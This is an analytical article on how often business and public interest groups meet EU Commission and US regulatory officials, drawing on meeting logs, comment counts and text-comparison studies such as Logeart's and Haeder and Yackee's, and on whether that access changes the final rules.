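Organisations can acquire political knowledge by hiring people who used to work in government. Belli and Beyers (2024), in *The Revolving Door and Access to the European Commission*, tested whether such hiring brings meetings. They linked a 2014–2015 survey of EU-level interest organisations to the Commission's log of meetings from November 2014 to December 2015. The full results are in Belli's doctoral thesis, *Exploring the Revolving Door Phenomenon Among European Interest Groups* (2024). Of 896 organisations, only 31% had a logged meeting, and over half of those had just one or two.

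Because so many organisations had no meetings, Belli and Beyers used a zero-inflated Poisson regression, which separately estimates whether an organisation gets access at all and how many meetings it has. They ran it on 746 organisations, 40% of which employed people with a public-sector background.

Hiring from the public sector made no significant difference to whether an organisation got access. Only the size of its staff and how often it had sought access did. For the number of meetings, the effect of hiring ex-officials depended on how much influence staff and leadership had over the organisation's lobbying, which Belli and Beyers measured on a scale from 0 (least) to 1 (most). By the model's coefficients, organisations that hired from the public sector had over 50% more meetings than similar ones that didn't at the top of the scale, and 56% fewer at the bottom. The difference disappears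 about two thirds of the way up, close to the sample average. Few organisations are at the very bottom, so the negative figure deserves little weight, but it is plausible that an ex-official is more useful in an office that is set up to lobby.

These are correlations at one point in time. Ambition might lead an organisation both to hire ex-officials and to pursue meetings, and Belli and Beyers make no causal claim. In *Revolving door benefits?*, Egerod, Rasmussen and van der Ploeg (2024) tried to get closer to cause and effect by following organisations over time. Their data cover 58 organisations and 32 former EU officials and politicians, with monthly meeting counts from late 2015 to 2018. They used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in an organisation's meetings after a hire with the change over the same months in organisations that hired an ex-official later. They left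 out organisations that never hired one, which removes a source of bias because organisations that do are probably different to begin with.

The chance of a meeting in a given month rose by about 5 percentage points after a hire, but this increase could be due to chance. For meetings on broad topics, where the Commission had not yet made a proposal, the rise was about 15 points and statistically significant, though it soon faded. Lobbying firms that work for paying clients gained about 18 points. Companies and NGOs had smaller gains that could also be due to chance.

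With 32 hires, the study could easily miss a moderate effect, so it doesn't refute Belli and Beyers. The two studies also measure different things. Belli and Beyers counted all staff with a public-sector background, including former parliamentary assistants and national civil servants, while Egerod and colleagues followed senior people for their first year in the new job. Together, the studies suggest that hiring a famous ex-commissioner helps access less than press coverage implies, except perhaps for lobbying firms. Having many staff who keep asking for meetings probably helps more.

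### The balance shifts between Commissions

The balance of meetings in the log has changed twice from one Commission to the next, which suggests that companies don't dominate it only because they have more money and technical knowledge. Table.Media's *Commission fewer lobby meetings under von der Leyen* (2024) counted 15,692 meetings held by commissioners and their cabinets between 2019 and 2024, 19% fewer than under the previous president, Jean-Claude Juncker. According to Table.Media's breakdown, reported by the news site Brussels Signal, NGO meetings rose by 8% to 2,747, while meetings with individual companies fell by 28% and those with business associations by 31%.

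The balance had shifted back by 2025, when companies had 40% of cabinet meetings and trade associations had 29%, according to Table.Media figures reported in The Good Lobby's *Who gets access to the EU Commission?* (2026).

| Period | NGOs | Business |
|---|---|---|
| Juncker, 2014–2019 | 15.9% | 67.5% |
| First von der Leyen Commission, 2019–2024 | 22.2% | 62% |
| Second von der Leyen Commission, 2025 | 16% | 69% |

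Cabinets had to publish their meetings throughout, so the December 2024 decision to extend the reporting rules to all managers can't explain the reversal.

The 2,747 NGO meetings are 17.5% of Table.Media's total of 15,692, not 22.2%, so the published shares must be based on a smaller total. The NGO share still rises when measured against the full totals, from about 13% under Juncker to 17.5%, so the increase is reliable even though the published levels are not.

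NGOs' share of meetings rose mostly because business had fewer meetings. Even if the number of NGO meetings hadn't grown, their share would have risen from 15.9% to about 21%. NGOs had 200 more meetings over five years, less than one a week across the whole Commission, while business had about 3,100 fewer. Brussels Signal's account nevertheless stresses how much more contact NGOs had under von der Leyen. The pandemic may have contributed to the drop in business meetings, although one would expect it to have cut NGO meetings as well.

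The shift also began early in von der Leyen's term. Kergueno's *100 days of Commission lobbying* (2020) compares the opening months of her Commission (over 1,400 meetings) with those of Juncker's (1,539). NGOs had 27% of the meetings under von der Leyen, up from 18% under Juncker. Juncker's figure was still 18% by June 2015, while corporate lobbyists had more than 75%, according to Global Issues' *Corporate Interests Dominate Lobbying With EU Policy-Makers* (2015). Companies are unlikely to have cut their lobbying departments just as a new president arrived, but the Commission's agenda did change. Von der Leyen's first term opened with the Green Deal, a programme of climate and environmental laws, and the commissioner in charge of it, Frans Timmermans, met groups such as WWF and the European Climate Foundation.

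The Commission has put competitiveness first in Ursula von der Leyen's second term. Table.Media's *Lobby contacts* (2026) links this priority to the Commission's more frequent meetings with companies. The aircraft maker Airbus had the most meetings of any company, and US companies had more than companies from any other country.

### Who asks and who agrees

The number of business groups explains a good part of their lead. If every registered organisation had the same number of meetings, business groups would have 47% of all meetings. They had about 67%, so some 20 percentage points need another explanation.

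Lobbying budgets are a likely explanation for who gets meetings, because they pay for staff to request them. Unlike most researchers, Belli and Beyers asked organisations how often they sought access to the Commission. Each extra point on their 2-to-10 scale is associated with about 40% more meetings. Larger staffs also bring more meetings, though each additional person adds less. When the model controls for staff and effort, civil society groups are not significantly less likely than business to get a meeting, nor do they get significantly fewer. This is the best evidence that officials mostly meet whoever asks. However, it comes from 2014 and 2015, and officials' attitudes may affect how often groups ask, since an NGO that expects to be refused will probably make fewer requests.

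Albareda and colleagues found that businesses had an advantage in getting meetings with advisers and directors-general, even after allowing for resources. They had no measure of how often groups asked for meetings, which could explain the difference between the two studies. Alternatively, directors-general may prefer to meet companies. Albareda and colleagues say their design can't separate these explanations, because every logged meeting needed both a group that wanted it and an official who accepted.

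The best evidence that officials' choices affect who gets meetings comes from comparing officials with each other. In the European Parliament, 14 of the 20 organisations with the most meetings represent commercial interests. But Porche found that members on the left met more civil society groups and members on the right more industry, even though they all work in the same building and hear from the same lobbyists. In the Commission, business had 84% of meetings with the cabinet of Valdis Dombrovskis, the commissioner for simplification, in 2025 and NGOs had 7%, compared with 69% and 16% for all cabinets. Lobbyists' choices about whom to approach could also explain these differences. A company that wants fewer reporting duties will naturally go to Dombrovskis, while a climate campaigner may not.

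Business probably leads in meetings mostly because business groups are more numerous and have more staff, while the Commission's priorities probably move that lead up or down by several percentage points. Those priorities affect both whom officials invite and what groups expect. A Commission that wanted to hear more from NGOs could therefore probably do so even if they had no more money, but only up to a point. Under the first von der Leyen Commission, when NGOs had their largest share, business still had 62% of the meetings.

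## US evidence: bank meetings under Dodd-Frank and White House rule review

The financial industry had 93% of US financial regulators' logged meetings while the regulators were drafting the Volcker Rule in 2010 and 2011. By comparison, business had about 67% of the European Commission's logged meetings in early 2025. The Volcker Rule bars banks from proprietary trading (speculating with their own money) and from owning or sponsoring hedge funds and private equity funds. It makes exceptions for activities such as market making, in which a bank stands ready to buy and sell a security so that its customers can trade when they want to.

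Paul Volcker, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, proposed the ban in 2009, and senior members of the Obama administration at first resisted it. According to Krawiec and Liu's *The Volcker Rule*, the White House adopted it in January 2010 as a concession to critics who thought its financial reforms were too soft on the banks. Congress put the ban into the Dodd-Frank Act and left regulators to decide how to distinguish market making from speculation. This is difficult because a bank that makes a market in a bond has to hold some of that bond, and it profits if the price rises. The banks stood to gain or lose a lot of money depending on how the agencies made the distinction.

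### Form letters and private meetings

Agencies usually don't have to disclose contacts that take place before they publish a proposed rule, so researchers know little about this stage. The Volcker Rule is an exception, because a new council of financial regulators asked for public comments in October 2010, a year before the proposal, and five agencies logged their meetings. Krawiec (2013), in *Don't "Screw Joe the Plummer"*, analysed the comments and the meeting logs.

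The council received about 8,000 letters, and 7,316 of them were copies or near copies of one letter that Public Citizen and other campaign groups had given their members. Another 515 people wrote their own. Their letters averaged 86 words, and one was just the word "regulate." Many of these people were furious with the banks, but their letters offered almost nothing on how to define proprietary trading. The longest comment, from the Securities Industry and Financial Markets Association (SIFMA), ran to 19,500 words. Industry letters cited statutes, court cases and market data, though Krawiec found that firms in the same line of business mostly repeated each other's arguments.

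The public was absent from the meetings. Krawiec counted these contacts between July 2010, when President Obama signed the act, and October 2011, when the agencies published their proposal:

| Who met the agencies | Meetings |
|---|---|
| Banks and other financial institutions | 351 |
| Law firms representing them | 35 |
| Financial trade associations, lobbyists and policy advisers | 32 |
| Public interest, labour, research and advocacy groups | 19 |
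| Paul Volcker, the rule's two Senate sponsors, and their staff | 12 |

The last two rows make up 6.9% of the total. JPMorgan Chase had 27 meetings, nearly as many as everyone in those two rows combined.

These figures count attendances, not separate meetings. The public interest groups' only meetings with the derivatives regulator, the CFTC, were held together on one day in March 2011. Banks also came in groups, but some had better access as well as more of it. In the same month, the chief executive of Goldman Sachs met the chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) with no other company present.

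Competing industries can sometimes make up for a missing public interest group, because each has a reason to expose the other's weak arguments. In this case, the agencies heard little dissent within the financial industry. Krawiec found that hedge funds, which might have welcomed a rule that stopped banks from trading against them, mostly worried about losing the banks' investments in their funds and argued for a narrow reading of the ban. Large institutional investors, whom the Senate sponsors had hoped to protect from conflicts of interest at their banks, hardly took part.

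Krawiec and Liu later extended the count to December 2013, when the agencies adopted the final rule. The table combines their categories for companies, trade associations, law firms and lobbyists:

| Share of meetings | Before the proposal (448) | From proposal to final rule (947) |
|---|---|---|
| Industry and its representatives | 93.1% | 81.7% |
| Public interest groups | 4.2% | 11.4% |
| Academics | 0.4% | 1.9% |

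Public interest groups went from just over one meeting a month to about four, perhaps because they found it easier to take part once there was a proposed text to respond to. The timing was a disadvantage, though, because earlier research cited by Krawiec suggests that agencies do much of their work before the proposal and change fairly little afterwards.

The second round of written comments was as lopsided as the first. Krawiec and Liu found only 381 unique letters among 18,450. About 60% of the unique letters came from industry and its representatives, and 4% came from public interest groups. Industry also used form letters, with insurers sending 20 copies of one and venture capital firms ten of another. Nearly a third of commenters discussed the market-making exemption, the rule's most disputed provision. Many warned that a narrow exemption would make securities harder to trade, and 16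 relied on a study by the Stanford economist Darrell Duffie, which banks had paid for through their trade group, SIFMA. Ten others challenged the study.

### The gap across Dodd-Frank

The Volcker Rule was one of almost 400 rules that Dodd-Frank required or allowed. The Sunlight Foundation, which campaigned for open government, counted meetings on all of them at three agencies over the law's first two years. Its *Big banks dominate Dodd-Frank meetings with regulators* compares the 20 banks and banking associations that spent the most on federal lobbying with a broad set of groups that wanted tighter regulation.

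| Agency | Top 20 banks and associations | Reform groups | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve | 393 | 17 | 23 to 1 |
| CFTC | 603 | 80 | 7.5 to 1 |
| Treasury | 302 | 145 | 2 to 1 |
| Total | 1,298 | 242 | 5.4 to 1 |

The total probably understates the industry's lead, because it leaves out every financial company below the top 20 but includes nearly every national reform group.

Treasury was different mainly because it was setting up the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a new agency that consumer groups cared about a lot. Reform groups discussed the bureau with Treasury 113 times and the top 20 banks and associations 78 times. Elizabeth Warren, who led that work, also seems to have reported meetings more diligently than other officials. Once the bureau was running, Treasury's ratio rose from 1.5 to 1 in the first year to 5.5 to 1 in the second. Reform groups could evidently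 get meetings when a subject mattered enough to them, but they couldn't keep up across hundreds of technical rules.

A later count, Sunlight Foundation's *What the banks' three-year war on Dodd-Frank looks like*, lists 2,118 meetings for the financial sector and 153 for reform groups, a ratio of 14 to 1. Reform groups appear to have had fewer meetings in three years than in two because the later figures count each meeting once, however many allied groups attended, and leave out organisations that appeared fewer than five times. The later count also includes many more financial companies. The two sides rarely met officials together, so officials seldom had the chance to hear one side answer the other. In meetings that included a reform group, an average of 85% of the participants were reform groups, and the financial sector's share of the meetings it attended was almost the same.

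### Did the banks get the rule they wanted?

Sunlight's clearest example of a change in industry's favour is in derivatives. The CFTC and the SEC had proposed to supervise companies whose dealing exceeded $100 million, but raised the threshold to $8 billion in the final rule. By Sunlight's figures, this exempted 85% of the companies that the proposal would have covered. The logs show no reform group at any meeting listed under "Derivatives Markets and Products." Sunlight concludes that the regulators gave in to pressure. The change was certainly a lobbying success, but a meeting count can't show whether the agencies had other reasons to think $100 million too low.

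Industry's share of meetings on the Volcker Rule was largest before the 2011 proposal, yet the banks disliked the result. They complained that it would make ordinary market making too risky. The meetings may still have prevented a proposal the banks would have disliked more, but nobody outside the agencies can know what the agencies would have written without those meetings. The agencies also expanded ten pages of statute into a 298-page proposal with 1,300 questions for commenters, which gave the banks many openings for further argument.

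The final rule was looser than the proposal on market-making but stricter on hedging. The agencies dropped a proposed requirement that market-making desks aim to earn their revenue mainly from fees and from the spread between buying and selling prices. But they tightened the exemption for hedging, which lets a bank trade to offset its own risks. Banks now had to analyse whether a hedge was correlated with the risk it was supposed to reduce, and their chief executives had to attest each year to a compliance programme. The access gap would have predicted the looser terms on market-making but not the stricter ones on hedging. A better explanation for the stricter terms is JPMorgan's loss of $5.8 billion in 2012 on trades it had described as hedging.

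Industry did better on timing. Dodd-Frank's deadlines implied a final Volcker Rule by about October 2011, but it arrived more than two years late. In December 2014 the Federal Reserve gave banks until July 2017 to make older fund investments comply. Paul Volcker wondered whether "lobbying is eternal" and sharply criticized investment bankers who could restructure whole industries but apparently couldn't restructure their own holdings.

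The larger rollbacks began in 2018, when Congress exempted most banks with less than $10 billion in assets. In 2019 the agencies dropped the correlation analysis for hedges, and in 2020 they let banks invest in venture capital funds and certain credit funds. Someone looking at the 2010–2013 logs would have expected these changes, but so would someone who knew only that a president hostile to Dodd-Frank had taken office in 2017 and appointed new regulators. The earlier meetings may have helped by establishing the arguments that the new officials accepted, but the logs don't show how much of the change was due to the meetings rather than the election.

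The Volcker Rule appears to have constrained the banks, because they spent the seven years after July 2013 trying to loosen it. Sunlight had reported that month a growing consensus that the rule would have so many exceptions that it would be meaningless. Political attention may have helped to preserve it. Krawiec cites an earlier finding by the political scientist Susan Webb Yackee that interest groups had less influence over rules that members of Congress were watching, and the Volcker Rule's Senate sponsors kept meeting the agencies.

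### Comparing rules before and after White House review

The outcome of a single rule can have many explanations, so comparing hundreds of rules is a better test. This is possible at OIRA, the White House office that reviews major rules, because it handles rules from many departments. With both the draft an agency sent to OIRA and the final text, researchers can measure how much the rule changed.

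Haeder and Yackee (2015), in *Influence and the Administrative Process*, began with 1,526 final rules that OIRA reviewed between January 2005 and June 2011. Only 126 had attracted any lobbying during that review. For those rules, they compared the draft and final text using plagiarism-detection software, which ignored small changes in punctuation and formatting and scored each pair from 0% (identical) to 100% (completely different). The average score was 18% and the median was 11%.

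A simple comparison of these scores could mislead, because lobbyists don't choose rules at random. They may pick the ones that OIRA was going to rewrite anyway. Haeder and Yackee therefore used a Heckman selection model, which works in two steps:

1. A regression on all the rules estimates how likely each one was to attract lobbying, based on things like its economic significance, the length of the review and the department that wrote it.
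2. A second regression, on the rules that did attract lobbying, estimates how the amount of text changed varies with the type and volume of lobbying. It includes a correction term from the first step, which is larger for rules that looked unlikely to attract lobbyists but did.

The second step also takes account of the rule's length and significance, how often OIRA had reviewed it before, how many White House budget staff came to the meetings, and which president was in office. The main results are:

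| Lobbying during the review | Associated difference in text changed (percentage points) | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Each additional interest group | +0.6 | Yes |
| Each additional lobbying firm | +1.9 | Yes |
| Each meeting with only industry present | +2.3 | Yes |
| Each meeting with only public interest groups present | +5.0 | No |
| All groups of the same type, compared with a mixture | −3.8 | No |
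| Each meeting with only Republican-leaning groups | +9.5 | Weakly |
| Each meeting with only Democratic-leaning groups | +8.4 | Weakly |

Rules that drew more lobbying changed more, as did rules on which industry lobbied unopposed. The model predicts about 11 points more change for a rule with five industry-only meetings than for a rule with none, which is as much as the median rule changed in total.

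Haeder and Yackee also expected OIRA to make more changes when the groups agreed with each other, because it could then grant a request without angering anyone. The results only partly support this. Agreement made no significant difference when they treated agreement among businesses the same as agreement among public interest groups. The effect appeared only when they counted industry's meetings separately or sorted groups by the party they gave money to, and the party results were only weakly significant.

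The data are consistent with OIRA ignoring public interest groups and also with OIRA listening to them more closely than to business. The estimated effect of unopposed lobbying by public interest groups is more than twice as large as the one for industry, but it isn't statistically significant because such meetings hardly ever happened, which makes the estimate very imprecise. The Regulatory Review's *OIRA's Impact on Rulemaking*, Haeder and Yackee's later summary of their research, says that public interest groups lobbied unopposed in only a handful of cases. Center for Progressive Reform's *New Research Affirms That Corporate Interest Lobbying at OIRA Holds Sway* nonetheless takes the result to mean that such lobbying doesn't increase the chance of a change, and suggests that OIRA is biased against regulation.

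The software also can't detect whether a change made a rule stronger or weaker. Haeder and Yackee describe two cases in which the changes matched what lobbyists wanted. In one, drug industry groups lobbied on a rule affecting asthma inhalers, and one of them asked for a delay. The final text gave the affected drug another year. No public interest group had lobbied on that rule. In the other, a union of administrative law judges lobbied on a Social Security rule. Officials had wanted to take over the scheduling of the judges' hearings and set a minimum number of cases a year. After the review, the scheduling takeover had become a three-year pilot and the minimum had been dropped. So groups other than businesses could win at OIRA, although the union was also defending its members' interests.

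Haeder and Yackee stress that the association they found may not be causal. It is still much better evidence than a count of meetings, because they looked at the text itself, after the agency had already responded to public comments. They didn't count changes that lobbyists had won earlier, which were already in the draft, so the results could understate lobbyists' influence over the whole process.

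### The argument about OIRA's visitors

The Center for Progressive Reform, a think tank that favours stronger regulation, had already attacked OIRA's meetings in a 2011 report, *Behind Closed Doors at the White House*. The report covers 1,080 meetings between October 2001 and June 2011, with 5,759 outside participants. Of these participants, 65% represented industry and 12% represented public interest groups. In 73% of the reviews that involved meetings, OIRA met only industry. The Environmental Protection Agency wrote 11% of the rules under review, but 41% of the meetings were about its rules.

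The Center also reported that rules with meetings were 29% more likely to change. This is weaker evidence than Haeder and Yackee's because it relies on OIRA's own record of whether a rule changed, which doesn't distinguish minor edits from major ones. It also doesn't allow for the possibility that controversial rules attract both lobbyists and revisions. A critic in The Regulatory Review (*CPR Report on OIRA's Meetings Ignores Their Context*) objected that OIRA under Obama simply had more regulation to review. That might explain why there were more meetings, but not why industry had so many of them.

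Cass Sunstein, who ran OIRA from 2009 to 2012, argues instead that if most visitors come from industry, it is because industry asks for more meetings. In *The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs* (2013), he writes that he knows of no meeting request the office refused. He accepts that this could in theory cause "epistemic capture", in which even neutral officials come to share the views of the people they listen to. In practice, he argues, rules change because of written comments and objections from other government departments, and he couldn't recall one meeting that produced entirely new information. Even if OIRA held 200 meetings with industry and none with anyone else, and the rule then changed exactly as industry wanted, the meetings might not have caused the change.

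Brookings' *Regulatory lobbying has increased under the Trump administration*, which compares the first years of the Obama and first Trump administrations, supports the claim about open doors, finding the same practice under both. It also found that the mix of visitors depends on what the government is doing. Meetings rose from 2.2 a week in Obama's first year to 3.9 in Trump's, and non-profit groups accounted for much of the increase. On rules that repealed or delayed existing protections, they had 1.2 meetings for every one that business had. Public interest groups can find the time and money to meet with OIRA when they have something to lose. Over the whole year, though, business still had most of the meetings.

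Epistemic capture is a concern even if meetings carry little new information, as Sunstein plausibly claims. If officials have already read industry's arguments in the written comments, their view depends on who wrote those comments. On the Volcker Rule, which didn't go through OIRA, industry wrote 15 times as many unique letters as public interest groups did, so a regulator who refused every meeting could still have heard mostly from banks.

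Sunstein's claim that the number and identity of the visitors reveal very little is the hardest to reconcile with the data. Two years later, Haeder and Yackee found that both were associated with how much a rule changed. Sunstein could reply that difficult rules attract lobbyists and also provoke objections from other departments, and that those objections cause the changes. Haeder and Yackee's model doesn't measure the objections, so it can't rule this out. But their study weakens the other half of Sunstein's explanation, that changes come from public comments, because agencies had already dealt with the comments before they sent OIRA the drafts in the study.

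The disagreement is narrower than it looks, because Sunstein concedes that a meeting can matter when it draws attention to one provision and offers a workable way to fix it. In a lecture, *OIRA and the Public* (The Regulatory Review, 2013), he recalls asking a prominent progressive visitor about seven objections to a rule the visitor supported. The visitor hadn't heard of any of them, and the meeting was useless. Sunstein points out that companies can waste meetings too, but they can more easily afford specialists who know the rule clause by clause. This would help explain why each additional lobbying firm was associated with about three times as much change as each additional interest group. On balance, the evidence suggests that meetings sometimes change rules, and that industry benefits more often because it has more meetings and can pay for better preparation.

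### The 2023 reform and its end

President Biden tried to change who asks for meetings. An executive order of April 2023 told OIRA to reduce "the risk or the appearance of disparate and undue influence," in the words of OIRA's draft guidance (2023), published the same day. OIRA received 38 written comments and held a public listening session before issuing the final version, *Guidance Implementing Section 2(e) of Executive Order 14094 (Modernizing Regulatory Review)* (2023), that December. One aim was to bring in people who had not historically requested meetings, and a notice in the Federal Register (2024) announced training sessions for them.

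This was a sensible response to the problem as Sunstein described it. An office that already accepts every meeting request can widen access only by persuading new groups to ask. Training could teach a small organisation how to request a meeting and what to bring. But it couldn't provide the staff needed to follow dozens of rules at once, and reform groups fell behind on this under Dodd-Frank.

The experiment ended after about 13 months, when President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, including the instruction on which the guidance was based. The 1993 order that requires OIRA to log its meetings stayed in force. In February 2025 Trump issued a new order that requires historically independent agencies to submit their rules for review too. The White House's *Interim Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14215* (2025) describes this requirement. It covers the SEC and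 the CFTC, which helped write the Volcker Rule. If they wrote that rule today, banks could take any argument they had lost at the agencies to OIRA, and so could reform groups if they had staff available.

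## EU evidence: whether groups with meetings win more changes to rules

Haeder and Yackee found that rules changed more when more lobbyists visited the White House, but their software couldn't show whether the lobbyists had asked for those changes. Researchers can check this in the EU, because since 2015 the Commission has published drafts of many regulations that it adopts itself and invited comments for four weeks before settling the final text. They can compare the draft, what each group asked for, and the final text.

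In *Does Access Mean Success*, Logeart (2024) compared 129,153 comments on 482 EU regulations with the European Commission's meeting log for 2014 to 2023. Among similar comments, those from groups that had met senior officials were about 25% more likely to succeed. It is debatable whether the meetings caused the difference.

The regulations fill in the details of existing laws, such as which chemicals a product may contain or how much energy an appliance may use. Of the 443 that Logeart breaks down by department, 132 came from health and food safety, 64 from agriculture, and only three from digital policy.

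### From a comment to a change in the text

Before the Commission publishes a draft, its departments agree on it and senior officials approve it, so the draft is a fair guide to what the Commission would have adopted if nobody had commented. The Commission also has no legal duty to respond to comments, so it has less reason than a US agency to make token changes for fear of a lawsuit.

In one case, the farm machinery association CEMA commented on draft rules for lighting products and attached a document with its edits in bold. The final regulation included exactly the changes CEMA wanted. To illustrate the method, suppose a similar association had asked the Commission to exempt "lamps designed for use in agricultural vehicles."

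Logeart removed passages with no legal force, such as footnotes and the explanatory memorandum, then compared each draft with the adopted text to find everything the Commission had added, deleted or reworded. On average, about 11% of the binding text changed, though in 62 regulations none of it did.

The next step was to look for the commenters' words in those changes. Software translated the comments into English, dropped small words such as "for" and "in," and reduced the rest to their stems. The invented request becomes "lamp design use agricultur vehicl," which is five words long. If any run of five words in a comment also appears in the changed text, the comment counts as a success.

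This text-reuse measure is easy to check but crude. If the Commission grants the exemption in its own words, as "light sources fitted to tractors," the software misses it. The software can also count a defeat as a win if a group quotes a clause of the draft to defend it and the Commission then deletes that clause, because the words match. Long comments also have more chances to match by accident. In the model, a comment twice as long has 2.3 times the odds of success.

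Logeart therefore built a second measure, using the language model GPT-4 to list the substantive changes in each article and the requests in each comment, then check whether the changes met the requests. A comment succeeded if at least one of its requests was met. On this measure, doubling a comment's length raises its odds of success by only 16%, so accidental matches are probably less of a problem. The measure is also stricter. Excluding citizens and anonymous commenters, 13% of comments succeeded, compared with 29% under text reuse.

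Language models also make mistakes at this kind of work. *DOCKET* (2026), a benchmark for AI-assisted comments on US rules, used a model newer than GPT-4 to find cases where a final rule had adopted a commenter's wording. A human annotator who couldn't see the model's labels confirmed 80% of them. GPT-4's error rate on EU regulations may be higher or lower, but it is probably not close to zero.

To find out who had access, Logeart matched commenters to the meeting log by register number and name, correcting typing errors by hand. A group counted as having access if it had at least one logged meeting before the Commission adopted the regulation, even if that meeting was years earlier and about something else.

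The draft paper gives the number of meetings in the log as 36,101 in the introduction but 39,098 in the data description. A third figure, 45,047, is higher because it counts attendances. The inconsistency probably doesn't matter much for the main result, which depends only on whether a group had any meeting. A bigger problem is that heads of unit didn't have to publish their meetings in those years, so some groups that Logeart counts as having no access may have known the officials drafting the rule very well. That would make the groups with and without recorded meetings more alike than they look, and would tend to hide some of the effect of access.

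### How large the advantage is

Groups with access wrote comments that were about twice as long. They were also more likely to be from the EU and to write in English, French or German. In a simple comparison, the effect of a better comment could therefore look like the effect of access. To avoid this, Logeart used these traits and the type of organisation to estimate how likely each commenter was to have access, then paired comments from groups that had access with comments from similar groups that did not. This left 3,802 comments. A second method kept more of the data by giving more weight to the comments that were most alike within each regulation. The final regressions also allowed for differences between regulations, since some are easier to change than others.

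The two samples and two measures of success give four estimates of how much access raises the odds of success, all between 22% and 29%. Three are statistically significant at the 5% level, and the fourth just misses it. Odds compare the chance of success with the chance of failure, so a comment with a 12% chance of success has odds of 12 to 88. Raising those odds by 25% makes them 15 to 88, which is a 14.6% chance. A well-connected group would therefore win at least one of its requests in about 15 comments out of 100, compared with 12 for a similar group without access.

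The average hides large differences by the number of meetings and the rank of the officials:

| Access before adoption | Difference in odds of success | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 meetings | +1% | No |
| 4–8 meetings | +17% | No |
| 9–26 meetings | +52% | Yes |
| 27–311 meetings | +49% | Yes |
| Any meeting with a cabinet member | +26% | Yes |
| Any meeting with a commissioner | +41% | Yes |
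| Any meeting with a director-general | +52% | Yes |
| Any meeting with the president, a vice-president or the High Representative | +63% | Yes |

These figures use the GPT-4 measure and the paired sample. Organisations that meet Commission officials regularly have an advantage, though it stops growing after about two dozen meetings. An organisation that gets only one meeting, as a small charity might, apparently gains no advantage from it.

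The figures by rank are harder to interpret, because groups that meet the president have usually met other officials too. When Logeart put all four ranks into one model, only meetings with the president, vice-presidents and High Representative still made a significant difference (about 39%).

### Access compared with volume

Business has more meetings than NGOs, and meetings go with success, so it is tempting to conclude that access explains why business gets more of what it wants. The numbers don't support this. Suppose, generously, that access raises the chance of success itself by 25%. If 46.4% of business associations' comments come from groups with access, the average association comment gets a boost of 0.25 × 46.4%, or 11.6%. The same calculation for the other groups gives:

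| | Business associations | Companies | All business | NGOs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comments | 2,580 | 2,835 | 5,415 | 1,141 |
| Share from groups with access | 46.4% | 27.2% | 36.3% | 37.0% |
| Average boost from access | 11.6% | 6.8% | 9.1% | 9.2% |
| Share successful (GPT-4 measure) | 15.0% | 12.2% | 13.6% | 13.5% |
| Number successful | 388 | 347 | 735 | 154 |

Access makes the average association comment 2% more likely to succeed than the average NGO comment (1.116 ÷ 1.092). Business as a whole has no such advantage, because most companies that comment have never had a logged meeting. Even if access raised the chance of success by 50%, association comments would be only 4% more likely to succeed than NGO comments.

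Business sent 4.7 times as many comments as NGOs and had 4.8 times as many successes (735 against 154), almost exactly the ratio expected from the number of comments alone. On the text-reuse measure, business also did better per comment (31% against 24%), which widens the ratio of successes to about 6 to 1, but most of that gap still comes from the number of comments.

On these figures, access can explain only a small part of business groups' higher success rate, although Logeart writes that access drives it. Associations' comments succeed 11% more often than NGOs' on the GPT-4 measure, and access would explain about two points of that. Associations may have more of the frequent, high-level meetings that matter most, which would increase the boost they get from access, but that boost would have to be several times larger to explain the whole gap.

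The comparison is a little unfair to civil society, because the feedback form has separate categories for environmental and consumer organisations. Adding their 238 comments to the NGOs' reduces the ratio of business to civil society comments from 4.7 to 3.9. The same change can also be counted as several successes. If 20 associations ask for the same exemption and get it, the data show 20 successes for one new exemption in the regulation.

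Volume alone doesn't bring success either. Citizens sent 93% of the comments, but only 0.06% of theirs matched a change on the text-reuse measure. As with the thousands of form letters on the Volcker Rule, officials can't do much with a comment that doesn't propose anything specific. Logeart read a sample of the successful comments and found that many, especially those from companies, had won an exemption for the commenter's own sector. Others had won delays to the start date, in some cases of up to ten years. Business's advantage is that it has the resources to write thousands of comments that detailed.

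Organisations that both met officials and commented had about 20 meetings each, compared with about six for all organisations that had meetings. A large Brussels office produces both meetings and comments, so an NGO with more staff would probably have more of each.

### Connections, information or better organisations

Groups with more meetings could win more changes to rules for several reasons. They may use the meetings to give officials useful information, or officials may favour people they know. A group may also learn how the Commission works and so write better comments. Or it may be a capable organisation, which helps it both get meetings and win changes.

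Logeart separates these explanations by looking at when a group met officials and which ones it met. When von der Leyen's first Commission replaced Juncker's in December 2019, some officials left and others stayed. A group that had met officials who left would have kept its knowledge of the institution but lost those contacts. Meetings held after the Commission had adopted a regulation can't have influenced it, so if they predict success, the likely reason is the organisation's own ability.

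| Meetings | Explanations that could apply | Difference in odds |
|---|---|---|
| From three months before the draft until adoption | All four | −19% |
| Earlier, under the same Commission | Connections, inside knowledge, quality | +11% |
| Under the previous Commission, with officials who stayed | Connections, inside knowledge, quality | +60% |
| Under the previous Commission, with officials who left | Inside knowledge, quality | −12% |
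| After adoption | Quality | +9% |

Only the 60% is statistically significant. Logeart concludes that long-standing connections matter more than information, inside knowledge or quality, and calls the evidence suggestive.

Many of the officials who stayed were probably directors-general, who are civil servants and don't have to leave when the politicians do. The 60% may therefore reflect dealings with the people in charge of technical work, where expertise counts, as much as personal loyalty. The estimates are also imprecise. The 9% for meetings after adoption is compatible with anything from about −24% to +55%, so quality could still account for the whole 25%.

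The estimate in the first row, for meetings about a draft, is slightly negative. This is the most surprising result, because the estimate should be positive if lobbyists changed officials' minds in those meetings. Perhaps the groups that needed the meetings were already at a disadvantage.

Logeart (2025), the newer version, makes a stronger claim. Its abstract now calls political connections "the key driver" of the effect, and describes a further test that compares the same organisation when its connections were active and when they weren't. This controls for any difference in quality that stays constant.

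Even so, matching comments on their length, word length and language doesn't account for the quality of their data or how much they ask for, both of which could matter a lot. A group that knows the Commission well may ask for a small correction it is likely to get, while an outsider asks for a ban. The insider will then have a higher success rate, even though it may have changed the rules less.

Another possible explanation is that officials prefer to meet groups they agree with, and later accept requests they already liked. Measuring changes against the published draft limits this problem, because officials would normally have put anything they wanted into the draft. But a department might have wanted a two-year delay and lost the argument with other departments before publication. An industry comment asking for the delay would then give it a reason to reopen the question. If the delay were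 adopted, the comment would count as a success even though the department's own preference was the main cause.

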